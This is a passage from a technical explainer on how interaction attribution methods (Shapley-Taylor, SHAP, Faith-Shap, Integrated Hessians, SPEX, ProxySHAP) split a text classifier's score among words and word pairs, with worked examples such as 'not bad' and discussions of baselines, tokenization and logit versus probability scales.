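| Meta-attributions | attribution of the word when it is alone | masked inputs and any attribution method |

### Three words

The function $x_1x_2x_3$, with a zero baseline and the input $(1,1,1)$, is a pure interaction of three features.

| Method | Each word | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Möbius split | 0 | 0 (the triple gets 1) |
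| IH, augmented IH | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Shapley-Taylor, Sum of Powers | 0 | 1/3 |
| SHAP interaction values, Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 |

The four-way comparison of two features gives 0 when the third is absent and 1 when it is present. Shapley-Taylor gives the case where it is present a third of the weight, so each pair value is 1/3. SHAP gives that case half the weight, so each pair value is 1/2, split equally between the two features. Every feature has a Shapley value of 1/3 and belongs to two pairs, so its SHAP main effect is 1/3 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/6. IH values match the probabilities of drawing two balls from a bag of three with replacement: 1/9 for each main effect (the same ball twice) and 2/9 for each pair (two particular balls in either order). Augmented IH gives the same values as IH because its correction covers only interactions of one or two features.

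Every method in the table except the Möbius split satisfies completeness, meaning that the values of the three words and three pairs sum to 1. In each of these methods, a word's value plus half the sum of its two pair values also equals 1/3. This leaves one free number, as in the two-word case.

Faith-Shap's main effect of −1/6 is a regression coefficient, so it can be negative even for a feature that never lowers the output. With one feature present, Faith-Shap's values give −1/6, and with two they give −1/6 − 1/6 + 1/2 = +1/6. The true output is 0 in both cases, so every error has size 1/6. Shapley-Taylor's values give the correct output for single features but 1/3 for every two features. Over the six partly masked versions, the squared errors sum to 1/6 for Faith-Shap, 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.63 for IH. Faith-Shap is therefore the best choice of the three for an analyst who wants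 to predict the output when words are missing, but its main effects are not the effects of words alone.

SHAP and Faith-Shap agree here only because there are three features. For a pure interaction of four features, SHAP gives each feature −1/4 and each pair 1/3, while Faith-Shap gives −1/5 and 3/10. SHAP's main effect for a pure interaction of $s$ features is $1/s - 1/2$, so it becomes more negative as the group grows, reaching −0.4 for each word in a ten-word interaction worth +1.

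Sum of Powers and Shapley-Taylor divide the score differently when the exponents are unequal. For $x_1^2x_2x_3$, Shapley-Taylor still gives every pair 1/3, while Sum of Powers gives 3/8 to each of the two pairs that contain $x_1$ and 1/4 to the third pair.

The phrase "not very good" shows how these rules handle interactions of several sizes. Suppose a classifier gives the following logits, which are invented, as they were for "not bad".

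| Words present | Logit | Words present | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | "not very" | −0.5 |
| "not" | −0.5 | "not good" | −1.5 |
| "very" | 0 | "very good" | +2.8 |
| "good" | +2 | "not very good" | −2.5 |

"Very" has no effect by itself. It raises the logit of "good" by 0.8 but lowers the logit of "not good" by 1. The three-word interaction is the second change minus the first, −1.8. For the methods that need gradients, the values below are computed from the simplest function that matches all eight scores.

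| Method | "not" | "very" | "good" | "not", "very" | "not", "good" | "very", "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius split (plus −1.8 for the triple) | −0.5 | 0 | +2 | 0 | −3 | +0.8 |
| Shapley-Taylor, Sum of Powers | −0.5 | 0 | +2 | −0.6 | −3.6 | +0.2 |
| SHAP, Faith-Shap | −0.2 | +0.3 | +2.3 | −0.9 | −3.9 | −0.1 |
| Augmented IH | −0.7 | −0.2 | +1.8 | −0.4 | −3.4 | +0.4 |
| IH | −1.45 | 0 | +1.25 | −0.4 | −1.9 | 0 |

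Every row sums to −2.5 once the triple is included. The interaction between "very" and "good" is positive in three rows, negative in one and zero in another. The values differ because "very" and "good" interact by +0.8 when "not" is absent and by −1 when it is present, and each method combines these into one number differently. Shapley-Taylor gives the first case twice the weight of the second, so its value is positive. SHAP weights them equally, so its value is negative.

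SHAP and Faith-Shap give "very" a main effect of +0.3, although the word alone changes nothing. IH gives the correct 0, but only by coincidence, because +0.2 of leakage from "very good" cancels −0.2 from the triple. "Not" and "good" have by far the largest interaction under every method, so an analyst looking only for the strongest pair would find the same one with any of them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest methods that push interactions of three or more words into the pairs, such as Shapley-Taylor, for finding strong interactions of a chosen size. They consider repeated methods such as IH more suitable for emphasising interactions of all sizes up to that size.

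### Attribution as reallocation

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, apply similar accounting to methods that give one number per feature. They expand the model in a Taylor series around the baseline and sort the terms by the features that appear in them. All the terms that contain only feature $i$ add up to its independent effect $\psi(i)$. The terms that contain exactly the features in a group $S$ add up to an interaction effect $J(S)$. Deng and colleagues prove that $J(S)$ equals the Harsanyi dividend, which is the name in game theory for the Möbius coefficient. In this framework, an attribution is a weighted sum of these effects:

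$$a_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\,\psi(j) + \sum_{|S|>1} w_{i,S}\,J(S)$$

The fourteen methods differ only in the weights. In the paper's example, a model recognises a study room with the function $3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$, where each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture. The Shapley value gives the book its independent effect of 3 and a third of the interaction, for a total of 3.67. Occlusion, which removes one feature and records the drop in output, gives the book the entire interaction, for a total of 5. It also gives the entire interaction to the desk and again to the lamp.

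Deng and colleagues propose three principles for the weights. A feature should get all of its own independent effect, an interaction should be divided only among the features involved in it, and the shares of an interaction should add up to the whole. The Shapley value and IG satisfy all three. Occlusion violates the third because it counts the interaction in "not bad" twice, giving a total of 4.5. Occluding whole patches of an image also violates the second, because each pixel gets credit for interactions that involve only its neighbours. Removing whole phrases from a text and giving every word the phrase's score would cause the same problem.

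One of their fourteen results, that gradient × input allocates only a feature's first-order term and none of the interactions, needs a qualification. It holds if the model is linear, as the method assumes, or if the analyst takes the gradient at the baseline. In practice, analysts take the gradient at the input, where the slope for "not" already includes its interaction with "bad". That is why gradient × input gave "not" +3 instead of −0.5. The table of examples in Baniecki and colleagues also shows interactions in the method's attributions.

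If two methods both satisfy the framework's three principles, they give the same score to every feature that takes part in no interaction, and differ only in how they divide interactions among features. The principles don't specify how large each share should be, so they can't be used to choose between the Shapley value and IG. They also concern a single number per feature, so they don't determine how much of that number a matrix should put on the diagonal.

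### Finding interactions in long inputs

Computing these indices exactly requires scoring every subset of words. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that earlier interaction methods handle at most about 20 features. Their method, SPEX (Spectral Explainer), handles about 1,000. It assumes sparsity, meaning that a small number of interactions determines most of the output.

SPEX describes the model's outputs on masked inputs with a Fourier transform, which has a coefficient $F(T)$ for every group of words $T$:

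$$v(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|}F(T)$$

For "not bad", the Fourier coefficient of "not" is −0.625. Multiplying it by −2 gives +1.25, the average effect of "not" with and without "bad", which is the main effect as Yates defined it for fertilisers. The pair has a coefficient of 0.875, and multiplying this by 4 gives the interaction of 3.5. Fourier coefficients contain the same information as Möbius coefficients. Kang and colleagues prefer Fourier coefficients for the search because small errors in the outputs stay small, whereas the Möbius transform can amplify them.

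SPEX finds the large coefficients without checking every group. It chooses masks that sort the coefficients into 256 buckets and let it calculate each bucket's total from the outputs. If a bucket contains only one large coefficient, shifting the masks flips the sign of the bucket's total in a pattern that identifies the words in that coefficient's group. The shifts follow an error-correcting code, so SPEX can recover the words even when smaller coefficients change some of the signs. It repeats this with three random assignments of coefficients to buckets. When it identifies a coefficient in one assignment, it subtracts that coefficient from the other two, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its bucket.

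Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Methods that assign one number to each word give "never" and "fails" positive values, while SPEX identifies the double negative as an interaction between the two words.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 features and interactions of up to five. This is far fewer than the 79 million possible groups, but still a lot of computation for a large language model. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs. It masks random selections of words, records the model's outputs, and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict them. These are small decision trees that split on whether particular words are present, and each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients, without running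 the original model again, and keeps the largest.

Trees suit this task if interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a large coefficient for a group comes with large coefficients for its subgroups. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues tested for this hierarchy on 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They listed the groups with the largest coefficients, removed one feature at a time from each group, and checked what share of the resulting subgroups were also on the list. The average was consistently above 80%. The trees did worse in simulations where interactions were sparse but not hierarchical.

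Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also train trees on masked outputs, but skip the Fourier step. Their method, ProxySHAP, calculates interaction indices directly from the leaves of the trees, which is much faster when the trees are deep. Because the trees only approximate the model, ProxySHAP can add an estimate of the interactions in their errors:

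$$\text{index of the model} = \text{index of the trees} + \text{index of the errors}$$

This equation is exact, but the second term on the right has to be estimated from a limited sample. For Shapley interactions, the bound on its variance grows in proportion to $n^{k-1}$, where $n$ is the number of features and $k$ is the size of the interaction. In tests on 32 tabular datasets, the correction improved pair values in small and medium-sized problems, but could make larger interactions less accurate. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, which would include most single sentences but few whole reviews.

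Without the correction, ProxySHAP gives two words an interaction of exactly zero if they never occur on the same path through a tree. The classifier may therefore have an interaction between them that the trees did not capture.

With any of these estimators, the analyst must still choose how to divide the score. ProxySHAP can calculate up to ten indices from the same trees, and the Fourier coefficients from SPEX convert into Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap values by fixed formulas. An analyst could therefore run the model once on a set of masked inputs and compare several divisions with little extra computation.

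### Is it safe to stop at pairs?

SPEX found important interactions among more than two features. In one test, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle. In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

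These examples come from tasks that require combining several facts, so they don't establish how common such interactions are in sentiment classifiers. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) also points out that the annotators supplied a flat set of items, which is a poor match for the interactions SPEX reports. Agreement with the annotations confirms that SPEX found relevant sentences, but not that the model combined them as SPEX reports.

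The hierarchy in ProxySPEX, in which large groups rarely appear without their subgroups, doesn't justify stopping at pairs, because Fourier coefficients would show this pattern even if the subgroups had no effect. For example, the pure interaction $x_1x_2x_3$ has eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset, so it would score 100% on the hierarchy test even though its Möbius coefficients for words and pairs are all zero.

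A good fit is also weaker evidence than it seems. If an analyst randomly masks each word half the time, the best prediction of $x_1x_2x_3$ from single words explains 43% of the variation in the output. Adding pairs raises this to 86%, even though the function has no pairwise interaction.

A short list of word groups of any size can be a better summary than a matrix of pairs. For film reviews of 256 to 512 words, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues found that about 200 Fourier coefficients predicted the output as well as the full set of coefficients from the trees. Even a 256-word review has 32,640 pairs. They concede that interactions are harder to read than one number per word, and a list that mixes single words with groups of four is harder still. To check a suspicious pair in a short sentence, the analyst can repeat the four-way comparison with a third word present and absent, which takes eight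 runs for "not very good".

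## Which choices about text change the split?

In the worked examples, each word was a single variable that ran from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Real classifiers receive embeddings, so an analyst has to decide which numbers represent a word, which values represent its absence, and which values lie between absence and presence. The analyst also has to decide whether to explain the logit or the probability. These decisions can change the main effects and interactions even when the classifier, the sentence and the formula stay the same.

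### Adding up the embedding dimensions

In DistilBERT, Integrated Hessians (IH) gives an entry to every pair of embedding numbers. Janizek and colleagues turn these into entries for words by summing over the embedding dimensions. If $p$ runs over the dimensions of word $i$ and $q$ over those of word $j$, the entry for the two words is

$$\Gamma_{ij}^{\text{word}} = \sum_p\sum_q \Gamma_{ip,\,jq}$$

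With 768 dimensions per word, each entry is a sum of 589,824 numbers, even on the diagonal, where $i$ and $j$ are the same word. Only 768 of the numbers in a diagonal entry pair a dimension with itself. The rest are interactions between different dimensions of that word, and they count towards its main effect.

If a word has the two-number embedding $(1, 1)$ and the classifier's logit is the product of the two numbers, IH with a zero baseline gives 1/4 to each of the four entries. They sum to 1, which is also the word's stand-alone effect. Adding only the two diagonal entries would give 1/2, and the matrix would no longer satisfy completeness.

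It makes sense to include these interactions because single dimensions usually have no meaning of their own. Rotating a network's embedding space and undoing the rotation in its first layer would change the entries for single dimensions, but not the predictions or the sums for words. IH also gives exactly these sums when the analyst treats each word's degree of presence as one variable, as in the formula for "not bad".

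The drawback is that positive and negative entries can cancel. Suppose two words have the embeddings $(u_1, u_2)$ and $(v_1, v_2)$, and the logit is $u_1v_1 - u_2v_2$. If all four numbers are 1, the interaction is $+1$ between the first dimensions and $-1$ between the second, so the entry for the two words is zero. This is correct, since the logit is 0 whether one, both or neither word is present. But a near-synonym of the second word with the embedding $(1, 0.5)$ would have an interaction of 0.5 with the first word. A zero in the matrix therefore doesn't show that the network processes two words independently.

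*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026), which deals with text-generating models, instead combines the dimensions by taking the length of a token's attribution vector, the square root of the sum of squares. In the last example, Integrated Gradients (IG) gives the first word +0.5 and −0.5 for its two dimensions, so the sum is 0 and the length is about 0.71. Positive and negative values can't cancel in a length, which helps when ranking tokens by importance. But lengths are never negative and don't add up to the change in the score, so they can't be used to split it.

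### Word pieces and special tokens

Tokenizers often split rare words into pieces. The analyst can add up the pieces' entries to get entries for whole words, as with the dimensions. A word's main effect then includes the interactions among its pieces, which is sensible if the pieces mean little separately. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that reports attributions by word by default, because word pieces and special tokens can be hard to interpret.

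With IH, adding up the entries for a word's pieces gives the same result as treating the word as one unit from the start, but the number of pieces still affects the split. Suppose "not" combines with a two-piece word, and the interaction is the product of all three tokens' degrees of presence and totals 1. IH gives the two-piece word a main effect of 4/9, "not" 1/9 and the pair 4/9. If the tokenizer had kept the word whole and the network had multiplied two tokens instead of three, each word would get 1/4 and the pair 1/2. Neither word has any effect by itself in either case, but IH puts more of the interaction into the main effect of the word with more pieces.

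The Shapley-Taylor index also depends on whether tokens are grouped into words before or after it is computed. Computing it on the three tokens and then summing by word gives the two-piece word a main effect of 1/3 and the pair of words an interaction of 2/3. Masking both pieces together gives a main effect of 0 and an interaction of 1. An analyst who wants results for words should therefore mask whole words.

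Models like DistilBERT also add start and end markers to the text and fill short inputs with padding tokens. The sample code on PyPI for Path Explain, the software that accompanies IH, uses a baseline of 128 padding tokens. The markers therefore differ between baseline and input, as the words do, and get their own main effects and interactions. The start marker probably matters, because the classifier makes its prediction from the network's output at that position. The padding tokens after the end marker are the same in the baseline and the input, so their main effects and interactions are zero.

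"This movie was not bad" has five words and two markers, so its matrix has 49 entries if no word is split. Janizek and colleagues published a matrix that shows only the five words and leaves out the diagonal. If they used the baseline from the sample code, 29 of the 49 entries are missing, and a reader can't check whether the matrix adds up. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues avoid this in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) by keeping the markers and padding the same in the baseline and the input, so that these tokens get zero. Two analysts who both report "a padding baseline" can therefore be dividing different totals.

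The sample code also simplifies the model by letting the network attend to all 128 positions, including the padding that an attention mask would normally make it ignore. According to a comment in the code, this isn't quite the right way to use the mask, but the output is fairly similar. The function being explained is therefore slightly different from the classifier in normal use.

The baseline in the code replaces words with padding but keeps their positions. It goes through DistilBERT's embedding layer, as the original text does, and that layer combines each token's embedding with one for its position. The matrix therefore describes the effect of having "bad" rather than padding in fifth place. It doesn't measure how much the classifier relies on word order.

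### What does an absent word look like?

Aghababaei and colleagues list four common baselines for text. The zero baseline fills the embeddings with zeros. The padding baseline uses the embedding of the padding token, and the mask baseline uses the embedding of the mask token, which stands for a hidden word when a language model learns to fill in blanks. The mean baseline is the average of all the embeddings in the model's vocabulary.

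The "zero-embedding" baseline that Janizek and colleagues use is the embedding that results when every token number is zero, which is the number for padding. Someone who repeats their analysis with vectors of zeros is using a different baseline.

None of the four is clearly the right way to represent an absent word. A mask token suggests that some word belongs in the gap. The network normally ignores padding, so training does little to ensure a sensible response when padding isn't ignored. A mean embedding probably doesn't match the embedding of any actual word. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, warn that fixed baselines like zero embeddings and padding can produce inputs unlike any in the training data, and that a model may behave erratically on them.

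The baseline affects the split even if the network behaves well. If the replacement embedding for "not" resembles "not" in the directions the classifier uses to detect negation, then "not" is partly present at the baseline, which changes the effect of "bad". The table again uses the function $-0.5a - 2b + 3.5ab$, with "bad" fully absent at the baseline.

| "Not" at the baseline | Total to divide | "Bad" on its own | Interaction | IH main effect of "bad" | IH pair value |
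|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | +1 | −2 | +3.5 | −1.125 | +1.75 |
| half present | +1.25 | −0.25 | +1.75 | +0.19 | +0.875 |
| fully present | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 | 0 |

"On its own" here means that only "bad" moves away from the baseline. Its effect goes from −2 to +1.5 as the baseline contains more of "not", and the interaction disappears when "not" no longer changes. Fumagalli and colleagues give the general formulas for a function with linear terms $\beta_i x_i$ and $\beta_j x_j$ and a product term $\beta_{ij}x_ix_j$. If the baseline values are $b_i$ and $b_j$, the main effect of feature $i$ and the interaction are

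$$(x_i - b_i)(\beta_i + \beta_{ij}b_j) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta_{ij}(x_i - b_i)(x_j - b_j)$$

The main effect of one feature includes a term that contains the other feature's baseline value. That term disappears only when the baseline value is zero or the features don't interact. In real embeddings, zero has no special status for a nonlinear network, so setting every number in a word's embedding to zero doesn't guarantee that the word is neutral.

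Aghababaei and colleagues look for a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the attributions add up to the model's output rather than to its difference from the baseline output. This makes the total easier to interpret but doesn't make the baseline neutral. For "not bad", a baseline with "not" fully present and "bad" one-third present has a logit of exactly 0. Relative to that baseline, "bad" has an effect of +1, "not" has none, and there is no interaction.

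Fumagalli and colleagues give an example in which the baseline is far from zero. Their sentiment model scores text between −1 and 1. It gives "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" a score of about 0.81, but it gives 0.54 even when all the words are missing. The explanation therefore divides only 0.28 among the words, and someone who saw only the final score could easily overestimate the words' contribution.

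### Averaging over many baselines

When there is no natural baseline, Janizek and colleagues suggest Expected Hessians, which averages the IH matrix over many baselines $x'$ from the training data $D$:

$$\Gamma_{ij}^{\text{EH}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\left[\Gamma_{ij}(x; x')\right]$$

The software draws a training example and a random point on the line between it and the input, calculates the second derivative at that point, and repeats, without completing the matrix for any one baseline. The matrix entries add up to the model's output on the input minus its average output on the training data. In simulated tabular data, averaging over baselines detected known interactions better than either of the two single baselines that Janizek and colleagues tried, but they used a single baseline for their text examples.

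For text, the baselines would be other sentences, which the software has to line up with the input by position. The word opposite "not" might be "very" in one draw and padding in another, if the sentence is too short. Suppose a share $q$ of the baselines has "not" in this position, none has "bad" opposite the input's "bad", and all the remaining words behave like a zero baseline. The average effect of "bad" on its own is then $-2 + 3.5q$. If $q$ is 1%, this is about −1.97, close to the value for a zero baseline. It becomes positive once $q$ exceeds 57%. In Expected Hessians, the main effect for "bad" also includes leakage from the interaction, so it is $-1.125 + 2.625q$, which becomes positive once $q$ exceeds 43%.

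Functional ANOVA, which extends the analysis of variance to arbitrary functions, uses the same kind of average. It defines a feature's main effect as the average output with that feature at its real value, minus the overall average output. All the other features vary over some distribution. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three versions by what that distribution is:

- The baseline version puts all the weight on one baseline, which gives stand-alone effects.
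- The marginal version uses the values that the other features take across the whole dataset.
- The conditional version uses the values they take when the feature in question has its actual value.

The marginal and conditional main effects can differ a lot because words don't occur independently. Suppose "bad" is rare, and "not" appears in 1% of all contexts but in 30% of those with "bad". The marginal main effect of "bad" is then about −1.97, and the conditional main effect is about −1.10. Most of the difference arises because "not" reverses "bad" more often in the conditional average. But the −1.10 also includes −0.145 from the separate effect of "not", which is attributed to "bad" only because the two words tend to occur together.

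Fumagalli and colleagues simulated correlated features with a function that used three features and ignored a fourth. At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional main effects were equally high for all four. That could be useful to someone asking which features carry information about the output, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know what the classifier does with a particular word.

Researchers disagree about whether the replacement for a removed feature should depend on the features that remain. Jumelet and Zuidema describe the argument from causality theory that it should not, because removing a feature is an intervention and should break its connection with the others. The opposing argument is that unconditional replacements create unnatural inputs. For example, random replacements for "movie" in "this movie was not bad" would often produce nonsense. A language model can fill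 the gap with plausible words, but these may bring back part of the meaning that the analyst was trying to remove. For a question about how a classifier combines "not" and "bad", unconditional replacement is easier to defend, as long as the analyst checks that the classifier's outputs on the altered sentences are reasonable.

Averaging also hides variation. If half the baselines contain "not", the average effect of "bad" is −0.25, although the effect is either −2 or +1.5 for each baseline. This function is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed. For such functions, Fumagalli and colleagues prove that averaging over independent features gives the same result as using a single baseline at their means. Neural networks don't have this form, so using a mean embedding as the baseline can give a different answer from averaging over real words.

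### Between the baseline and the sentence

IG and IH also use points on the straight line from the baseline to the sentence, and these points may be far from any real word. To avoid this, *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) places evenly spaced points on the line and replaces each with a nearby vocabulary word, adjusted so that every embedding value still moves steadily from the baseline towards the input.

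This makes the individual tokens more realistic, but a path could still go through real words in an order that makes no sense. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) raises the same objection in genetics, where replacing each value with a valid one can still produce a combination that nobody has observed. Its solution is a path that passes only through training examples. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several alternatives, including curved paths designed to stay near realistic inputs, and proposes choosing the path by how the model's predicted probabilities change along it.

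A different path can change the split even when the classifier behaves well between the endpoints. In "not bad", the straight line increases $a$ and $b$ at the same rate, and IG gives "not" +1.25 and "bad" −0.25. Suppose instead that "bad" increases more slowly at first, so that $b = a^2$. IG along this path gives "not" +0.67 and "bad" +0.33. The endpoints, the classifier and the total are the same, but "bad" now has a positive attribution. The four-way comparison would not change.

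Some methods give up completeness to avoid changing all the words at once. Aghababaei and colleagues describe sequential IG, which replaces one word at a time with a mask token and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. If masking a word has the same effect as removing it, sequential IG gives the words in "not bad" the same values as occlusion, and both count the interaction twice.

How much the unnatural points matter seems to depend on the model. Liu and colleagues examined a prompt for which the language model Llama 3.2 1B predicted the word "liberal". The gradient at the actual prompt pointed to "Columbia" as an important token, but IG with a zero baseline put far more weight on the first few tokens. The cause was an attention sink, a well-known pattern in transformers in which early positions receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. At about 1% of the embeddings' full strength,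 the gradients were large and almost entirely concentrated on these positions. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the highest values.

This would be a bigger problem for IH's main effects than for IG. The first tenth of the path gets 10% of the weight in IG but 33% of IH's weight on first derivatives, which enter only the diagonal entries. The same tenth gets about 6% of IH's weight on second derivatives, so the problem would affect pair values less, unless the second derivatives there are also unusually large.

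A single prompt can't show how common the problem is, but Liu and colleagues also ran a larger test on six models and two datasets. They removed the tokens that each method ranked highest and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct next token. IG did clearly worse than gradient × input, which doesn't use a path, in six of the twelve combinations. The two were practically equal in five, including all four with Qwen models, and IG was better in one.

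The method of removing tokens also affected the comparison. For Gemma-3 1B on the first dataset, replacing tokens with zero vectors gave a drop of 0.69 for IG and 1.56 for gradient × input. With padding tokens, the drops were 0.81 and 0.80. But for Llama 3.2 3B, IG remained well behind with either replacement. So there is good evidence that the straight path can distort attributions in some language models. The evidence is weaker for sentiment classifiers, which are often smaller and designed differently, and the test didn't include interactions.

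More realistic paths haven't clearly solved the problem either. Aghababaei and colleagues, who were using a RoBERTa model, left out discretized IG, an earlier method that also moves through real words, because its developers' tests found no consistent improvement over ordinary IG on that type of model. Discretized IG also takes more computation because it has to search for suitable words at every step. Before adopting such a method, an analyst could plot the logit along the straight path. Sharp jumps near the baseline are a reason to distrust the main effects, though a smooth curve doesn't prove that the split is sensible.

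### Logits or probabilities?

Suppose two words each add 1 to the logit, and the baseline logit is 0. With both words, the logit is 2, so there is no interaction. The corresponding probabilities are 50% with neither word, 73.1% with one and 88.1% with both. The four-way comparison on these probabilities gives

$$0.881 - 0.731 - 0.731 + 0.5 = -0.081$$

The interaction appears because the probability has less room to rise as it approaches 100%. IH also detects it, but assigns only about −0.037 to the pair. The rest is included in the two main effects, which are 0.209 instead of 0.231.

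Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a pair's interaction on the probability scale, even if the two words' effects add exactly on the logit scale. With a baseline logit of −2, either of the same two words alone raises the probability from 11.9% to 26.9%, and both together raise it to 50%, an interaction of +0.081. With a baseline logit of −1, the interaction is exactly zero.

The distortion is much larger for words with strong effects. If "terrible" and "awful" each lowered the logit by 3 without any interaction, the probability of "positive" would go from 50% to 4.7% with either word and 0.2% with both. That is an interaction of +0.41 in probability. An analyst who looked only at probabilities could conclude that the classifier had learned something about repeated criticism.

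Saturation can occur in both probabilities and logits. Janizek and colleagues gave DistilBERT a series of phrases from "a bad movie" to "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". Its confidence that the phrase was negative rose from 99.81% to 99.84%, or from about 6.3 to 6.4 in logits. The three extra adjectives added almost nothing even in logits, so the conversion from logits to probabilities can't alone explain why they had so little effect.

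The logit is usually the better choice for studying how a network combines words, because converting it to a probability would add an interaction for any network. Probabilities are more relevant to someone who acts on them, for example when a website removes comments above a certain probability of being abusive. The logit and the probability are different functions, so they split differently into main effects and interactions.

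With more than two categories, softmax, the formula that converts logits into probabilities, also links the categories. In an emotion classifier, a word that raises the logit for "sadness" lowers the probability of "joy", even if it leaves the logit for "joy" unchanged. Poché and colleagues say their library explains logits by default because of this link, though users can choose probabilities or their logarithms instead. The logarithm is a third scale with its own interactions. On this scale, the two words that each add 1 to a logit of 0 have an interaction of −0.19.

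The sample code for Path Explain also explains a logit, but its model has separate logits for "negative" and "positive", and the code explains only the second. The probability depends on the difference between the two. If a pair of words raised both logits by 1, the matrix would show an interaction that had no effect on the prediction. Explaining the difference between the logits avoids this problem. Because IH satisfies linearity, subtracting the matrix for one logit from the matrix for the other gives the same result.

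The scale also matters when comparing models. The convolutional network that Janizek and colleagues compare with DistilBERT ends with a sigmoid, so it outputs a probability. They don't say whether their explanation of this network includes the sigmoid. If it does, the explanation's values are in units of probability, where a word's effect is at most a quarter as large as on the logit scale. At the network's predicted 2.4% probability of a positive review, a small change in the logit changes the probability by only about 0.023 times as much. This could account for part of the gap between the two networks' colour scales, as could unsmoothed kinks. The two plots may still be useful for comparing the signs within each network, but the difference in size is weak evidence of which network relies more on interactions.

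## How should an interaction matrix for a sentence be read?

The examples in *Explaining Explanations* come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences that people labeled by sentiment. Janizek and colleagues trained DistilBERT further on these sentences. It reached an accuracy of 0.907 on the validation set, compared with 0.82 for their convolutional network, which represented each word by only 32 numbers. They say DistilBERT's accuracy wasn't state of the art even then, and both networks are tiny compared with today's language models. The paper's plots are still useful examples because they are easy to misread.

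### Two heat maps for "this movie was not bad"

A shade in DistilBERT's heat map stands for a value about 270 times as large as the same shade in the convolutional network's, because DistilBERT's colour scale ends at 0.4 and the other ends at 0.0015. The two maps look equally colourful, but on a shared scale the convolutional network's map would look blank.

Unsmoothed kinks and different output units could explain part of this gap. The small values also limit how much the map can explain about the convolutional network. Five words make ten pairs, each with two cells. If no value lies beyond the colour scale, the twenty cells add up to at most 0.03 in either direction. If the explained output is a probability that falls from 50% at the baseline to the predicted 2.4%, interactions account for at most about 6% of the fall. The main effects, which the plot leaves out, account for the rest. According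 to Integrated Hessians (IH), then, this network nearly adds up the effects of its words. The absence of a large positive interaction between "not" and "bad" is more informative than the mostly negative interactions, which hardly affect the prediction.

Janizek and colleagues write that the convolutional network cannot capture patterns like negation, because it had no pre-training and is less expressive than a transformer. "Cannot" is probably too strong, because the network's filters read three or eight words at a time and some of them cover both "not" and "bad". The network may not have learned the pattern from this amount of training. One example sentence also can't explain a difference of almost nine percentage points in accuracy.

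### A positive interaction is not a positive phrase

In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", "painfully" has a negative attribution but a large positive interaction with "funny". Both are possible because a word's attribution is the sum of its row in the matrix, and the other entries in this row add up to a negative number that outweighs the interaction with "funny". That negative sum could come from the main effect of "painfully" or its interactions with other words. We can't tell which from the published plot because it leaves out the diagonal.

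The sign of an interaction gives the direction in which the joint effect of two words departs from the sum of their separate effects. It is not the sentiment of the phrase, although a positive interaction does go with a favourable phrase in both "not bad" and "painfully funny". Suppose "dull" and "clumsy" each lower the logit from 0 to −2, and together lower it to −3. Their separate effects add up to −4, so the interaction is −3 − (−4) = +1. The phrase is more negative than either word, but the interaction is positive because the two criticisms partly overlap.

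The same sign can arise in several ways. The logits in this table are invented, and some come from earlier examples.

| Words | First alone | Second alone | Both | Interaction | How they combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not", "bad" | −0.5 | −2 | +1 | +3.5 | reversal |
| "dull", "clumsy" | −2 | −2 | −3 | +1 | overlap |
| "very", "good" | 0 | +2 | +2.8 | +0.8 | reinforcement |
| "not", "good" | −0.5 | +2 | −1.5 | −3 | reversal |
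| "funny", "clever" | +2 | +2 | +3 | −1 | overlap |
| "very", "bad" | 0 | −2 | −2.8 | −0.8 | reinforcement |

An analyst can't tell from a positive interaction alone which of the first three rows applies. The analyst also needs the two stand-alone effects, and the diagonal of an IH matrix is not a reliable substitute for them because of leakage.

Janizek and colleagues plot the interactions in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the phrase whose extra adjectives barely changed DistilBERT's confidence. The adjectives interact positively with one another and negatively with "movie". They attribute this pattern to overlap, saying that the network spreads about the same amount of credit over more words.

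The overlap explanation fits the phrases with three or four adjectives better than the phrase with two. For "a bad, terrible movie", the plotted values run from −0.035 to 0, so "bad" and "terrible" do not have a positive interaction. Positive values appear only with the third adjective, and they reach about 0.02 with four. But the classifier's confidence had levelled off before the second adjective (99.81% with one and 99.83% with two), so overlap should have produced a positive value with two adjectives as well. Either something else must be offsetting it, or IH's weighting of the path obscures it.

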